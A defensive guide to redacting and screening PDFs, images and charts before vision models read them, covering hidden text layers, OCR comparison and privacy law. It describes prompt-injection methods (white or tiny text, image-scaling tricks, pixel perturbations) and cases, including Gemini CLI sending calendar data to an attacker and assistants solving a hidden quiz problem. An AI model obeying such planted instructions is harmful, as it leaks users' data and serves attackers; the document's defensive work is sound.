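# Redacting and moderating images, charts and page layouts for vision models

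## How a vision model reads a page and what a text filter misses

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and responds with text or actions. Companies, hospitals and public bodies use such models to read scanned letters, extract figures from charts, process invoices and operate software through screenshots. Many of the privacy and safety checks around these systems are text filters, which search typed or extracted text for names, account numbers, abuse or suspicious instructions but do not examine the image itself. Redacting and moderating images, charts and page layouts is meant to stop private information from leaving an organization, and harmful material from reaching a model, in forms that these filters cannot process.

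### From pixels to tokens

Before a language model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and replaces each token with a vector, a row of numbers. Images must also be converted into vectors. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book, divides a vision model into three parts: a visual encoder that turns the image into vectors, a language model that reasons and writes, and a connecting mechanism that lets the language model use the encoder's output.

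The best-known commercial developers keep most of their designs private, but Alibaba's Qwen team describes its own in the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). Software first resizes the image so that both sides are multiples of 28 pixels. The encoder then cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector of 1,280 numbers for each. The patches exchange information during this step, so each vector also reflects the patch's surroundings. A small network called the merger then takes four neighboring patches, which together cover a square of 28 by 28 pixels, and joins their vectors end to end. It projects the result into a visual token, a vector of the length that the language model uses for words (3,584 numbers in the mid-sized version).

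*A failure of Imagination* (2026), a study of the same model family, describes the visual tokens as then entering the language model's context like the embedding of any other token. Each visual token also carries its row and column on the page, which preserves the layout. The newer model in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) keeps the three parts and also feeds visual features from three depths of the encoder directly into the first three layers of the language model.

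Take a page image 1,120 pixels wide and 1,568 tall, roughly an A4 sheet scanned at 135 dots per inch. It holds 80 × 112 = 8,960 small patches, and four of them make a token. Counting in 28-pixel squares gives the same answer directly:

$$\frac{1120}{28}\times\frac{1568}{28}=40\times 56=2240 \text{ visual tokens}$$

Anthropic's *Vision*, the developer guide for the Claude models, uses the same 28-pixel square but caps an image at 4,784 tokens for Claude 4.7 and later and 1,568 for older models. Recent Claude models therefore receive this page at full size. For older ones, the resizing rule in Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* shrinks it to 924 by 1,294 pixels, which can make small text vanish or appear. OpenAI uses 32-pixel squares, so the page takes 35 × 49 = 1,715 patches before a billing multiplier of 1.2. Qwen3-VL seems to have moved to 32-pixel squares too, since *VTCBench*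 (2025) gives 784 tokens for a square image of 896 pixels, against 1,024 in Qwen2.5-VL. Google's *Media resolution* instead sets a token budget for each image, by default up to 1,120 tokens on Gemini 3 and 4.

Each model therefore represents a page somewhat differently, but the contents of a visual token are a bigger problem for a text filter. One 28-pixel square might hold a few letters of small print, the corner of a bar in a chart or part of a face. In Vo's notation, a text token *t* belongs to a finite vocabulary, while a visual token *v* can be any point in a *d*-dimensional space. A program can search text tokens for a surname, but it can't search visual tokens that way because they contain no spelled-out words. The model can also answer questions about a page without transcribing it, so there may be no transcript to check.

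### What the filter reads

A text filter receives characters that the user types or that come from files, usually PDFs. A PDF is a set of instructions for drawing pages that can combine text, line art and pictures. Its machine-readable characters form the text layer. A letter exported from a word processor has a text layer from the start, but a scan is a photograph of paper and has none until someone runs optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns pictures of text into characters.

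OCRmyPDF is a free program for this job, and the *Introduction* to its manual explains the usual procedure. The program draws each page as a picture, runs the OCR engine Tesseract over it and puts the recognized text back into the file as an extra layer. According to the manual, Tesseract cannot recognize handwriting, sometimes reports gibberish as text, and may read straight across two columns as if they were one. It returns words and their bounding boxes (rectangles given by pixel coordinates) but no headings or paragraphs.

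A filter that works from OCR output inherits all its errors. If OCR joins the wrong halves of two columns, a street address no longer looks like an address. Many privacy tools work this way. *LeakageBench* (2026) measures how much personal information redaction leaves behind in document images. The systems it covers include Presidio, which pairs Tesseract with a language-processing model that spots names, and Google's DLP service, which also works from OCR text.

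According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, the service converts each PDF page to an image, extracts its text, and gives Claude both. Several of Google's PDF settings also add the file's native text to the image tokens. A filter that examines only the text layer therefore checks just one of the two copies the model receives, and the PDF format doesn't require them to match.

### Five kinds of hidden channel

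A hidden channel is any part of a file that carries information to one reader (a person, a filter or a model) but not to another. The term doesn't imply bad intent, and most hidden channels are side effects of ordinary office software.

The most familiar case is text that exists only as pixels, as in scans, screenshots, handwriting or a name badge in a photograph. A text filter cannot read it without OCR, and even with OCR it will often read less well than the model does. Tesseract does poorly on languages that the operator has not specified in advance, whereas *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes adding 29 languages to its model's OCR training data. However, OpenAI warns that its models may misread small, rotated or non-Latin text, so OCR will sometimes catch a line that the model garbles.

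In a chart, the height or position of a mark shows the value. A person can measure a bar against the axis by eye, and a vision model can attempt the same, but text extraction returns only the title and whatever labels the designer added. Maps and ticked boxes on a form also convey information through position. OpenAI lists graphs with varying colors and line styles among the things its models struggle with. This makes the model's reading unreliable, but it doesn't make the chart safe to send.

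Spacing and layout can reveal redacted words. *Story Beyond the Eye* (Bland, Iyer and Levchenko, 2022) studies redacted PDFs and starts from the fact that most fonts give letters different widths. In Times New Roman, an *m* takes 1,593 units and a *t* takes 569. The letters in "martian", "templar" and "mineral" add up to 6,256 units for each word, while those in "cat" add up to 2,387. A black box exactly 6,256 units wide could hide any of the three longer words but not "cat". If the candidates are the names of eight people in a department, the width may leave only one. The surrounding words can also reveal what was removed, so a gap after "our head of cardiology, Dr." hides very little. *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning* (2026) measures this by having a Claude model guess the missing words from their context and calculating the share of removed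 tokens it gets right.

Content that the file stores but does not display is the most varied group. *Invisible Ink*, a talk for the PDF Association (Wermelinger, 2025), lists text with zero opacity, text of size zero, white text on white paper and text behind a picture. It also covers comments, document metadata, embedded files, page thumbnails and the replacement text that PDFs carry for accessibility. The file can store letters in a different order from the one on the page, so that the page shows "parrot" but a simple extractor returns "raptor". Fonts can also hold traces of deleted text. PDFs often embed only the letters that a document uses, so if someone deletes the name "John" but leaves the font alone, the font still contains a capital J that the remaining text doesn't use.

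Rejecting every file with invisible text would throw out many ordinary scans, because the text layer that OCR adds is normally invisible. Flagging only text with something painted over it is little better. According to OCRmyPDF's *Advanced features*, some OCR products draw their text and then paint over it, and OCRmyPDF cannot tell this from real text. A botched redaction also leaves characters under an opaque shape, and two of the 11 redaction tools that Bland and colleagues examined did this.

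Whether stored content is hidden also depends on the reader. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that their models do not receive an image's metadata, but a person who downloads the same photograph may be able to read the metadata with ordinary software.

The last channel consists of pixel changes too small for people to notice. The example page has three color values for each pixel, or about 5.3 million numbers, each between 0 and 255. The encoder computes from the exact numbers, so an attacker who shifts many of them by a step or two, tuning the shifts together, can sometimes push the visual tokens toward a chosen meaning. OCR can't detect these changes because they contain no letters. This attack takes far more skill than typing white text on a white page, and a change tuned to one model may not affect another.

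### Harm going out and harm coming in

Any of the five channels can leak private information or let in instructions or harmful content. A leak happens when nobody notices that a file still contains private information before it goes to a model provider or the public. Instructions and harmful content get through when the input check doesn't examine the part of the file that holds them. For example, white text on white paper could be a patient's old address in one document and an order to an AI system in another.

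An outgoing document has to withstand its most capable recipient, who may have forensic software and unlimited time. Incoming content has to be screened for what the specific model behind the filter can read at the resolution it uses. Harmful incoming content can also cause sensitive information to leak out. In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially written email could make the assistant reveal sensitive information. Microsoft patched the flaw and knew of no affected customers.

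Organizations use three defenses here, and it is easy to buy one while needing another.

Redaction changes the file. In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) define it as the selective removal of sensitive information, and they score separately how many sensitive statements a redactor removes and how many harmless ones it preserves. Their 514 test documents are all plain text. The PDF standard, as quoted by Wermelinger, says that software "shall remove all traces of the specified content", and that where a redaction region covers part of an image, it must destroy that part of the image data. A black rectangle drawn over intact text does not meet this requirement.

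Moderation judges a file without changing it. A person or a guard model (a separate model that classifies inputs or outputs as allowed or disallowed) decides whether the material is violent, hateful, sexual or otherwise against the rules. The material is then allowed, blocked or referred to someone.

Prompt-injection defense is about whose instructions a model should follow. Prompt injection means giving a model input that makes it depart from the instructions it was supposed to follow. In the direct form, the user types the offending text. In the indirect form, the text is in something the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page, an email or an invoice, and the user may never see it. Image prompt injection, in which someone other than the user places instructions in an image, is indirect. It can work because visual tokens enter the same context as the user's words, and a token's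 position there does not determine whose instructions the model should follow.

An invoice might end with a polite line asking for all future correspondence to go to a new email address. A moderation system will pass the line because it contains nothing offensive, and a redaction tool looking for patients' details may have no reason to remove it. But if the model treats it as a command, it could be the most damaging line in the file. An injection screen and a moderator would both pass a patient's diagnosis, because it contains no instruction and breaks no content rule.

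### An invented file from a clinic

In this invented example, a small clinic wants an AI service to summarize a four-page PDF. Before the upload, a text-only filter without OCR extracts the text layer and searches it for personal information and suspicious instructions.

Page 1 is a letter from a word processor. A clerk has used a drawing tool to cover the patient's name with a black rectangle, but the characters are still underneath. The text filter finds the name, while a colleague checking the page on screen sees only a black bar. If the clinic ignored the alert and the service forwarded both page images and extracted text, the model would receive the bar in the image and the name in the text. If the clerk had used a tool that deletes the characters, the filter would have found no name, but the width of the gap would still have been visible on the page.

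Page 2 is a scanned invoice with a patient's address, an insurance policy number and, in the margin, a pale gray sentence addressed to any AI system that processes the file. The scanner added no text layer, so the filter receives an empty string and passes the page. The filter logs a page with no text the same way as a page with no problems, unless someone has programmed it to distinguish them. OCR would probably recover the address and the policy number. It might miss the gray sentence, because faint text can disappear when an OCR engine separates ink from background, but the vision model might still read it.

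The bar chart on page 3 shows the pay of five members of staff. The clinic thought it harmless because it has no names, figures or axis. The text filter finds only the title, "Staff pay". But suppose the bars start from zero and are 300, 240, 180, 150 and 120 pixels high. Anyone who knows that the best-paid person earns $100,000 can work out that the others earn $80,000, $60,000, $50,000 and $40,000. Because the clinic has only five staff, they can also use the order of pay to make a reasonable guess at who earns what.

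Page 4 is a photograph of the reception desk. A patient stands at the counter, the receptionist wears a name badge, and a monitor in the corner shows part of the day's appointment list. The page has no text layer, so the filter again receives an empty string. OCR might read the badge, and perhaps a few appointments if the monitor is sharp enough, but it would return nothing for the patient's face.

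## Comparing what people, filters and models see in the same file

The clinic's filter extracted one version of the file and treated it as the whole document. A better check has five steps: list everything the file contains, render each page as an image, run OCR on the images, compare the OCR text with the text layer, and look at the exact image the model will receive. Free software can do most of this, but a person still has to judge the results.

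### Listing what the file contains

An inventory of a PDF has eight entries:

1. The text layer. Extraction programs differ in how much of it they return, so it is worth running two. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, reports that a common extractor called pdftotext skips text on a layer that someone has switched off, and also text beyond the outer edge of the page. ChatGPT could read both.
2. The rendered pages, with their number and dimensions.
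3. Embedded images at their full stored size. A page may show one corner of a photograph while the file keeps all of it.
4. Annotations, such as comments, highlights and form entries. Some appear on screen but not in print.
5. Alternative text, the descriptions that screen readers speak aloud. The description of a staff photo may name everyone in it.
6. Metadata, such as the author's name, the original title and the dates of editing.
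7. Attachments, which can be complete files. In office documents, a chart may also bring along the spreadsheet behind it.
8. Earlier revisions. Many programs save a change by adding it to the end of a PDF and leaving the old content in place, so a deleted paragraph can survive in the file. Digital signatures rely on this way of saving, so several revisions are not suspicious in themselves.

Tracked changes in Word files should also go into the inventory before anyone converts the files to PDF, because conversion can drop the changes and the clinic may still send the original Word file.

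The later steps can't replace this list because they compare stored text with what appears on the page, and an attachment has no page in the main document. Someone has to open each attachment as a separate file and start again at the first step.

### Comparing the text layer with the page

Next, software draws every page as an ordinary viewer would show it and runs OCR on the picture. For any region of the page, let *T* be the set of words in the text layer and *O* the set of words that OCR finds. Subtracting each set from the other gives two lists:

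$$T\setminus O\ \ \text{(stored but not visible)}\qquad\qquad O\setminus T\ \ \text{(visible but not stored)}$$

On page 1 of the clinic's file, the first list contains the patient's name, which is still under the black rectangle. Page 2 is a scan with an empty text layer, so the first list is empty and the second contains the whole invoice. On page 3, both sets contain only "Staff pay", so both lists are empty and the page looks consistent, although anyone can measure the bars. On page 4, the second list might contain the name on the receptionist's badge.

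Murray's program, PhantomLint, automates the first subtraction to find hidden instructions to AI systems. It uses a small language model to measure how closely each block of the text layer resembles ten typical phrases, such as "give a positive review". When a block looks suspicious, the program crops the smallest rectangle around it from the rendered page, runs Tesseract on the crop and lists the words that OCR did not find. The crop has to be small because comparing whole pages would miss a hidden phrase that also appears visibly elsewhere on the page.

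Murray built 26 test files that hid instructions with methods such as matching the text color to the background, using tiny type and placing pictures over the text. PhantomLint caught every method. Its false-alarm rate across 3,402 documents was about 0.092%, or roughly one in 1,100.

PhantomLint achieves this low rate by skipping almost all the text and running OCR only on blocks that resemble an instruction. An OCR engine that reads 99% of words correctly would produce about three false differences on a 300-word page, and about 3,000 across a thousand such pages. PhantomLint avoids most of these, but it also misses hidden names and diagnoses, and it has nothing to examine in a scan without a text layer. A privacy check has to compare all the text in both directions, so it needs another way to sort the differences.

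| Difference | Innocent causes | Causes for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the text layer that OCR cannot find | OCR missed small or faint print; a technical drawing or multilingual document has a layer switched off | A black box over text that is still in the file; hidden instructions |
| Words on the page that are missing from the text layer | Scans, logos, stamps and screenshots | The text filter has not checked these words |
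| Different words in the same place | OCR misreadings; hyphens and joined letters; a font with a faulty character table | A font that shows one word and stores another; an altered scan that kept its old text layer |
| The same words in a different order | Columns, tables and footnotes | A stored order that changes the meaning |
| No words in either | Blank pages | Faces, unlabeled charts and handwriting; a failed OCR run |

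In *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, Schlegel considers the first row from a judge's point of view. When a search finds a term that isn't visible on the page, the judge has to decide whether it is a glitch, an OCR error or a sign of hidden content.

The length of the unexplained text can help identify its source. OCR errors scatter single words and letters across a page, but if a whole sentence exists only in the text layer, a person or program probably put it there. In a searchable scan, the invisible text should repeat the picture, so "Srnith" in the text layer where the page shows "Smith" is almost certainly a misreading. An address that matches nothing on the page is harder to explain as a misreading. If the cause is still unclear, a person can copy the stored text into a plain document and read it.

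OCR can miss text that a person would see, and it can also read text that a person would miss. Murray found that Tesseract could read letters one shade darker than the white page behind them, which a person would not notice, so the comparison would wrongly treat them as visible. PhantomLint therefore blurs low-contrast areas before it runs OCR. It makes sense to keep the OCR results both with and without blurring, since the blurred version is closer to what a person sees and the sharp one may be closer to what a vision model can read.

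### Hidden text in court filings, manuscripts and emails

In July 2026 a man representing himself in a Connecticut court filed a motion containing instructions, in white 3-point type, for any AI model that read the document to produce output agreeing with him (Koebler, 2026, *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*). *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), by the law firm Harris Beach Murtha, reports that the judge found the instructions after noticing odd stretches of white space in the paper filings and looking closer. The plaintiff hid more messages after a warning, and on August 6 the judge took away his right to file electronically.

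The court doesn't use AI to process documents, so the case doesn't show that the instructions would have worked. But the opposing lawyers could easily have given the filing to an AI system. The white space was a lucky clue, because text behind a picture or on a switched-off layer doesn't always leave a gap. After the case, the law firm Holland & Hart advised litigators to examine styles, extracted text, metadata and PDF text layers in both their own and their opponents' filings.

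Brazilian courts had encountered the same tactic earlier. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a court that fined two lawyers for a petition with white text instructing the court's AI systems to review the petition but not challenge it. OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that Galileu, a Bahia labor court's AI tool, detected a hidden prompt in a filing.

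The organizers of ICML 2025, a major machine-learning conference, found hidden instructions in papers they had originally accepted. Murray found more in preprints (papers that authors post online, often before peer review). Some seemed intended to win favorable reviews. One was for any AI reviewer to include the phrase "methodically considered", so that the authors could tell whether a reviewer had used AI. Murray also found hidden instructions in CVs, nearly all of which were to recommend the candidate or do something similar.

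Most emails are written in HTML, so they can contain text that the recipient doesn't see. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) covers research by the security company Barracuda on emails whose visible part is meant to trick the recipient, while hidden instructions target the AI assistant that summarizes the inbox. In one example, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a fake priority task that changed a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign it analyzed was.

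Barracuda recommends removing hidden elements and invisible characters before an AI system reads a message. Comparison software may delete zero-width characters when it prepares text for matching, but it should count them first, because a large number in an ordinary email is a reason to look more closely. The organization should also keep the original message for any later investigation.

### What each provider passes to the model

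How much hidden text matters depends on which version of the file reaches the model. This varies between providers and sometimes between settings on the same service.

According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, the company's main programming interface extracts both text and page images from a PDF and gives both to models with vision. Choosing low detail reduces the images but leaves the text unchanged. The model receives only the text of Word and PowerPoint files, not embedded pictures or charts, so OpenAI suggests converting these files to PDF when the charts matter. If a clinic has checked only the text of a Word file, converting it will also send the model every unchecked picture. For spreadsheets, the service reads up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a summary written by a model.

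Claude also normally receives both the extracted text and the page images of a PDF, with one exception that developers can easily miss. Through the Converse interface of Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, Claude receives only the text unless the developer turns on citations, a feature for source references. Turning it on also sends Claude the page images. Anthropic estimates that a three-page PDF uses about 1,000 tokens in text-only mode and 7,000 in full mode, so a sudden jump in token use may be the first sign that images are being sent.

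Google's *Document understanding* describes the same combination for PDFs on Gemini 3, while other file types become plain text and lose their charts and formatting. It is less clear whether the default PDF setting includes native text, because Google lists native text for only the low, medium and high settings. Google Cloud's *Document understanding* lists OCR for scans on Vertex AI as off by default, so the model has to read the words from the image.

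A harmless test file can usually show what the model receives in a particular setup. The file needs one made-up word that appears only in a picture and another that appears only in the text layer. If the model can repeat both words, it receives both the picture and the text layer. The test is worth repeating after any change of model, interface or settings.

CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' AI assistant for lawyers, runs OCR on imported Word and PDF files and, according to the company, captures only text that a human eye can see. This should stop ordinary white-on-white instructions, but the near-white letters in Murray's tests show that the claim is too strong. Harris Beach Murtha makes the opposite mistake when it describes OCR as picking up every character whatever its color. White letters on an identical white background don't show up in the image, so OCR can't recognize them. With an OCR-only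 design, the model also gets no charts or photographs.

### The hidden quiz problem

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a small experiment in November 2026 that tested what AI assistants do when a PDF's text layer differs from its rendered page. The experiment used two algebra quizzes that looked the same when rendered, each showing five problems, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. The second quiz's text layer also contained a sixth problem, a request for the AI system to identify its provider and version, a request involving a cryptographic signature, and an instruction borrowed from *The Shining*. The second file also stored two of the visible questions in reverse order.

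Howard gave each file, in a fresh session, to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the same neutral request for a complete worked answer sheet. With the ordinary quiz, both assistants solved the five problems and the challenge. With the altered one, both also solved the invisible sixth problem:

$$t^2-11t+24=(t-3)(t-8)=0,\qquad t=3\ \text{or}\ t=8$$

Neither assistant visibly complied with the other hidden requests, and both kept the visible questions in their printed order. Claude noted on its answer sheet that the sixth problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and included it for completeness. Codex wrote that it treated embedded notes to AI systems as content, not instructions, but it also solved the sixth problem.

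Howard ran each assistant only once on each file and could not see how either product processed the PDF, so the results don't give a failure rate, and other versions might behave differently. Still, the source of the sixth problem is in little doubt.

An injection screen would have had trouble catching the hidden problem, because it reads like an ordinary quiz question and looks nothing like the phrases on PhantomLint's list. A full comparison of the text layer and OCR would have flagged it, because a whole line was in the text layer but missing from the OCR output. In the clinic's file, the equivalent might be an invisible extra entry in a list of prescriptions. A model could copy that entry into the summary even if it followed no suspicious instructions.

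### How resizing can change a picture

A person and a model can also see different things in a file without any text layer, because many services shrink large images before the model processes them. Take a row of pixels with brightness values between 0 (black) and 255 (white):

$$20,\ 20,\ 220,\ 20,\quad 20,\ 20,\ 220,\ 20,\quad \ldots$$

A row of pixels that repeats the values 20, 20, 220, 20 looks dark with fine bright dots at full size. To shrink the row to a quarter of its length, software replaces each group of four pixels with one. If it keeps only the third pixel of each group, every new pixel is 220 and the row turns nearly white. If it averages the group, every new pixel is (20 + 20 + 220 + 20) / 4 = 70, a dark gray. An OCR program that treats anything above 128 as paper would classify the nearly white row as blank paper and the dark gray row as solid ink.

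Real programs mostly use more elaborate averages, which differ from one program to another. In an ordinary photograph the differences are usually slight. For small print, the amount of shrinking matters more. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch is 2,480 pixels wide and 3,508 tall, and 6-point type on it is 25 pixels high. The rules that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for images give these results:

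| Model and setting | Size of the page the model receives | Height of 6-point type |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 2,480 × 3,508 | 25 pixels |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 1,623 × 2,296 | 16 pixels |
| Older Claude models | 924 × 1,307 | 9 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, low detail | 362 × 512 | 4 pixels |

PDF pages follow separate rules. Anthropic's servers set the dimensions of the page images, and the developer cannot change them. Google shrinks large pages to fit within 3,072 by 3,072 pixels and enlarges small ones to 768 by 768.

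If a filter runs OCR on the full scan, it may catch words that a model can't read once the image has been shrunk. This does little harm beyond an unnecessary alert. A picture is dangerous when its message becomes readable only after shrinking, because the filter and the user have already looked at the original.

### The Trail of Bits demonstrations

In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits published *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, which describes pictures that looked harmless at full size but showed readable instructions once a commercial product had shrunk them. In the most serious demonstration, a user uploaded such a picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, which then sent the user's Google Calendar data to an attacker's email address.

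For the attack to work, the user had to upload the attacker's picture, and the attacker had to know which shrinking method the product used. The attack also relied on Gemini CLI showing no preview of the shrunken version and on a default configuration that automatically approved every tool call to Zapier, a service that links apps. If the user had needed to confirm each call, they would have had a chance to stop the theft even after the model had read the instructions.

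Trail of Bits also made the image trick work on Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's website and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the AI service Genspark. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture, so even a careful user would not have seen the version the model received. The company reports successful demonstrations but no success rates, and it describes the calendar theft only for Gemini CLI.

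Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking images. If a product does transform an image, Trail of Bits says it should show the user the version the model receives, even in command-line tools and programming interfaces. It advises against relying on a supposedly safer shrinking method, because the problem is not confined to the three common methods it studied. It considers limiting what the model can do without explicit confirmation a stronger defense than any treatment of the image.

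Some vendors have since made the advice about size easier to follow, although neither Anthropic nor OpenAI presents its changes as a response to Trail of Bits. Developers using Anthropic's service can now set "oversized_image" to "error", which makes the service refuse images it would otherwise shrink and report the largest size that fits. Shrinking remains the default, and the setting does not work for PDFs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 shrinks large images by default, but GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra keep the original dimensions unless a side exceeds 65,535 pixels, and they reject images that need more than 30,000 patches. Google, whose products made up most of Trail of Bits' list, still scales large PDF pages automatically. None of these documents shows whether the 2025 attacks would work on today's products.

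A provider's upload limit is usually too high to prevent shrinking. Anthropic accepts images of up to 8,000 pixels on a side, but even its high-resolution models process at most 2,576. An image that one model receives at full size may also be shrunk for another. Newer Claude models receive a screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels at full size, while older ones receive it at 1,456 by 819.

### Checking the image that the model receives

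Anthropic advises developers to inspect the actual images they send, mainly to make sure that compression hasn't made text hard to read. For a safety check, this inspection is enough only if the service doesn't resize the image afterward. Anthropic publishes the code for Claude's resizing rule, so developers can shrink an image themselves, inspect the result and set the service to refuse any image that still needs resizing. The only other change to the image's dimensions is a strip of empty padding, less than 28 pixels wide, at the right and bottom edges. Animations need separate treatment because Claude receives only the first frame of a GIF, while a person sees all of them.

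The clinic could handle its PDF in the same way. It would render the four pages, shrink them to the right size for its model, run OCR and the text filter on the shrunken pictures, and send those pictures in place of the PDF. The staff, the filter and the model would then all work from the same pixels, and the text layer, attachments and earlier revisions would not be sent. But the model would lose the extracted text and have to read all the small print from the images, which may cause more mistakes. It would still receive everything visible on the pages, including the patient's address and the pay chart.

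## Deciding what is personal information and finding it on the page

Before software can cover the address and insurance policy number on a clinic's invoice, someone has to decide which kinds of information to hide. The software then has to find every instance of that information on the page.

### Direct identifiers, linkage keys and contextual identifiers

A direct identifier names a person or gives a way to reach them, such as a name, postal address, email address or phone number. A linkage key is a number or code that leads to a person through a lookup. A policy number such as HX-40917 means nothing to a stranger, but someone at the insurance company can look up whose policy it is. A contextual identifier, such as a date, a place or an employer's name, fits many people, but several of them together may fit only one. *LeakageBench*, which tests redaction in document images, uses these three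 groups and counts direct identifiers and linkage keys as critical.

If a clinic covers the patient's name and address on an invoice but leaves the policy number, the insurer will still know who the patient is, though a stranger won't. If the clinic covers the policy number too, the invoice still shows the date of the visit, and if the clinic saw only one patient that morning, the receptionist will know who it was.

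Covering every contextual identifier would solve this problem but can make a document useless. The advertising invoices in LeakageBench contain 5,784 dates on 222 pages, about 26 per page.

US health privacy law relies mainly on a list of what to remove. Under the HIPAA rule in the eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, an organization can make health records count as de-identified by removing 18 kinds of identifier. These include names, phone numbers, email addresses, Social Security numbers, medical record numbers, account numbers, fingerprints, full-face photographs and any other unique number or code. The list covers identifiers of the patient's relatives, employers and household members as well as the patient's own.

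HIPAA also requires removing everything except the year from dates connected with the patient, and removing any location more specific than a state. The first three digits of a ZIP code may stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. Otherwise, they must be changed to 000.

A list of 18 kinds of identifier is fairly easy to turn into software settings. But an organization can't rely on the list alone if it knows that the remaining information could identify someone. For example, a search for all 18 kinds would miss the phrase "the governor's husband".

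### The European test

Article 4(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and gives names, identification numbers and location data only as examples. Under Recital 26, an explanatory passage in the same law, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that an organization or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them.

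The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives the most detailed reading of this test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The public consultation on the draft runs until October 30, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

For the EDPB, identifying someone means distinguishing them from other people in a given context, so that they can be treated differently. This doesn't require a name. In one of its examples, a camera shows a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both, so that combination is enough to identify them.

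The chance of identification has to be insignificant in practice, given the cost, time, technology and extra information needed, but it doesn't have to be zero. The EDPB warns against assuming that nobody would want to try, because motives are hard to prove and can change. It also counts help from others, since a business partner that lacks the skill to re-identify people could hire a company that has it.

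The result can therefore depend on who receives the document. If a hospital sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute, the EDPB looks at the institute's own ability to identify the patients. But if a retailer sends customer records to an agency that analyzes them on the retailer's behalf, the retailer's ability counts, so the records are personal data for the agency too. A service that summarizes files on the clinic's instructions is probably in the same position as the agency. Covering the patient's name would make a leak less harmful, but the GDPR would still apply as long as the clinic could look up the policy number.

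A public release must meet a higher standard. The EU's highest court has held that a press release must be judged from the viewpoint of investigative journalists, among others, because it is meant for them and they have better research skills than the average reader.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the same court ruled on pseudonymized data, in which codes replace names and someone keeps the key. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular and sent some of the comments to Deloitte under codes. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), such data isn't always personal for every recipient, because the codes may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. The agency still had a duty to tell people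 that their comments would go to Deloitte, because that duty arose when it collected the comments, and it could identify the people who wrote them at that point.

Under the ruling, replacing names with labels such as "Patient 17" before sending a page to a model may make the page anonymous for some recipients, but the sender still has duties toward the patient.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 4(1). Under the new text, quoted in Privacy World's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026), information would not be personal for an organization that couldn't identify the person, and would not become so just because a later recipient could. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected that the proposed definition was narrower than the court's case law.

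The EDPB and the Commission disagree mainly about data that one organization passes to another. In the EDPB's view, if an organization is reasonably likely to pass data on, and the next recipient may well be able to identify people, the data is indirectly personal for the sender too. Under the Commission's text, the recipient's ability to identify people would no longer have made the data personal for the sender.

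The member states sided with the regulators. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reports that the Council of the EU, which represents them, agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition. The Council also wants new wording on pseudonymization and on when someone is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament can't begin until Parliament agrees its own position, and the existing definition applies in the meantime.

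A detector can't apply a legal test that depends on who receives the data. It needs a fixed list of things to look for, so the clinic has to apply the law before writing the list. For a summary of an invoice, the list could include names, addresses, phone numbers and every policy or invoice number, with dates shortened to the year. A contract that forbids the AI company from identifying patients is a poor reason to shorten the list, because the EDPB accepts such terms only as a supplement to technical measures.

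### Finding text through OCR

There are two main ways to find the listed items on a page. The more established one starts with the words and bounding boxes from OCR. A text detector then searches the words for items such as names and numbers, using fixed patterns or a small language model trained to label names in context. Finally, software draws the smallest rectangle that encloses the words the detector marked.

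Suppose OCR finds "Ana" between 100 and 140 pixels from the left edge of the page and "Ruiz" between 148 and 196, both on a line that runs from 300 to 320 pixels below the top. If the detector marks "Ana Ruiz" as a name, the rectangle covering it runs from (100, 300) to (196, 320).

If OCR misreads "Ruiz" as "Ru1z", the detector may mark only "Ana", and the rectangle will stop at 140 pixels and leave the surname visible. A line break can make the rectangle too large. If "Ana" ends one line and "Ruiz" starts the next, the smallest rectangle around both words covers almost two full lines. This hides the name, but also so much other text that the page may no longer be useful.

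### Asking a vision model for boxes

A vision model can identify and locate personal information without OCR. It receives the page image and a prompt that lists the kinds of information to find, and it outputs a type and four coordinates for each item. The models in LeakageBench gave coordinates on a scale from 0 to about 1,000, whatever the size of the page, and software converted them to pixels.

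Because the model writes coordinates as text, it can produce an answer that software can't parse or a box outside the page. The coordinate scale also limits precision. On an A4 scan 3,508 pixels tall, one step is about 3.5 pixels, so rounding can move the top or bottom of a box by almost 2 pixels. This error is small for a headline but noticeable for a line of print 25 pixels high.

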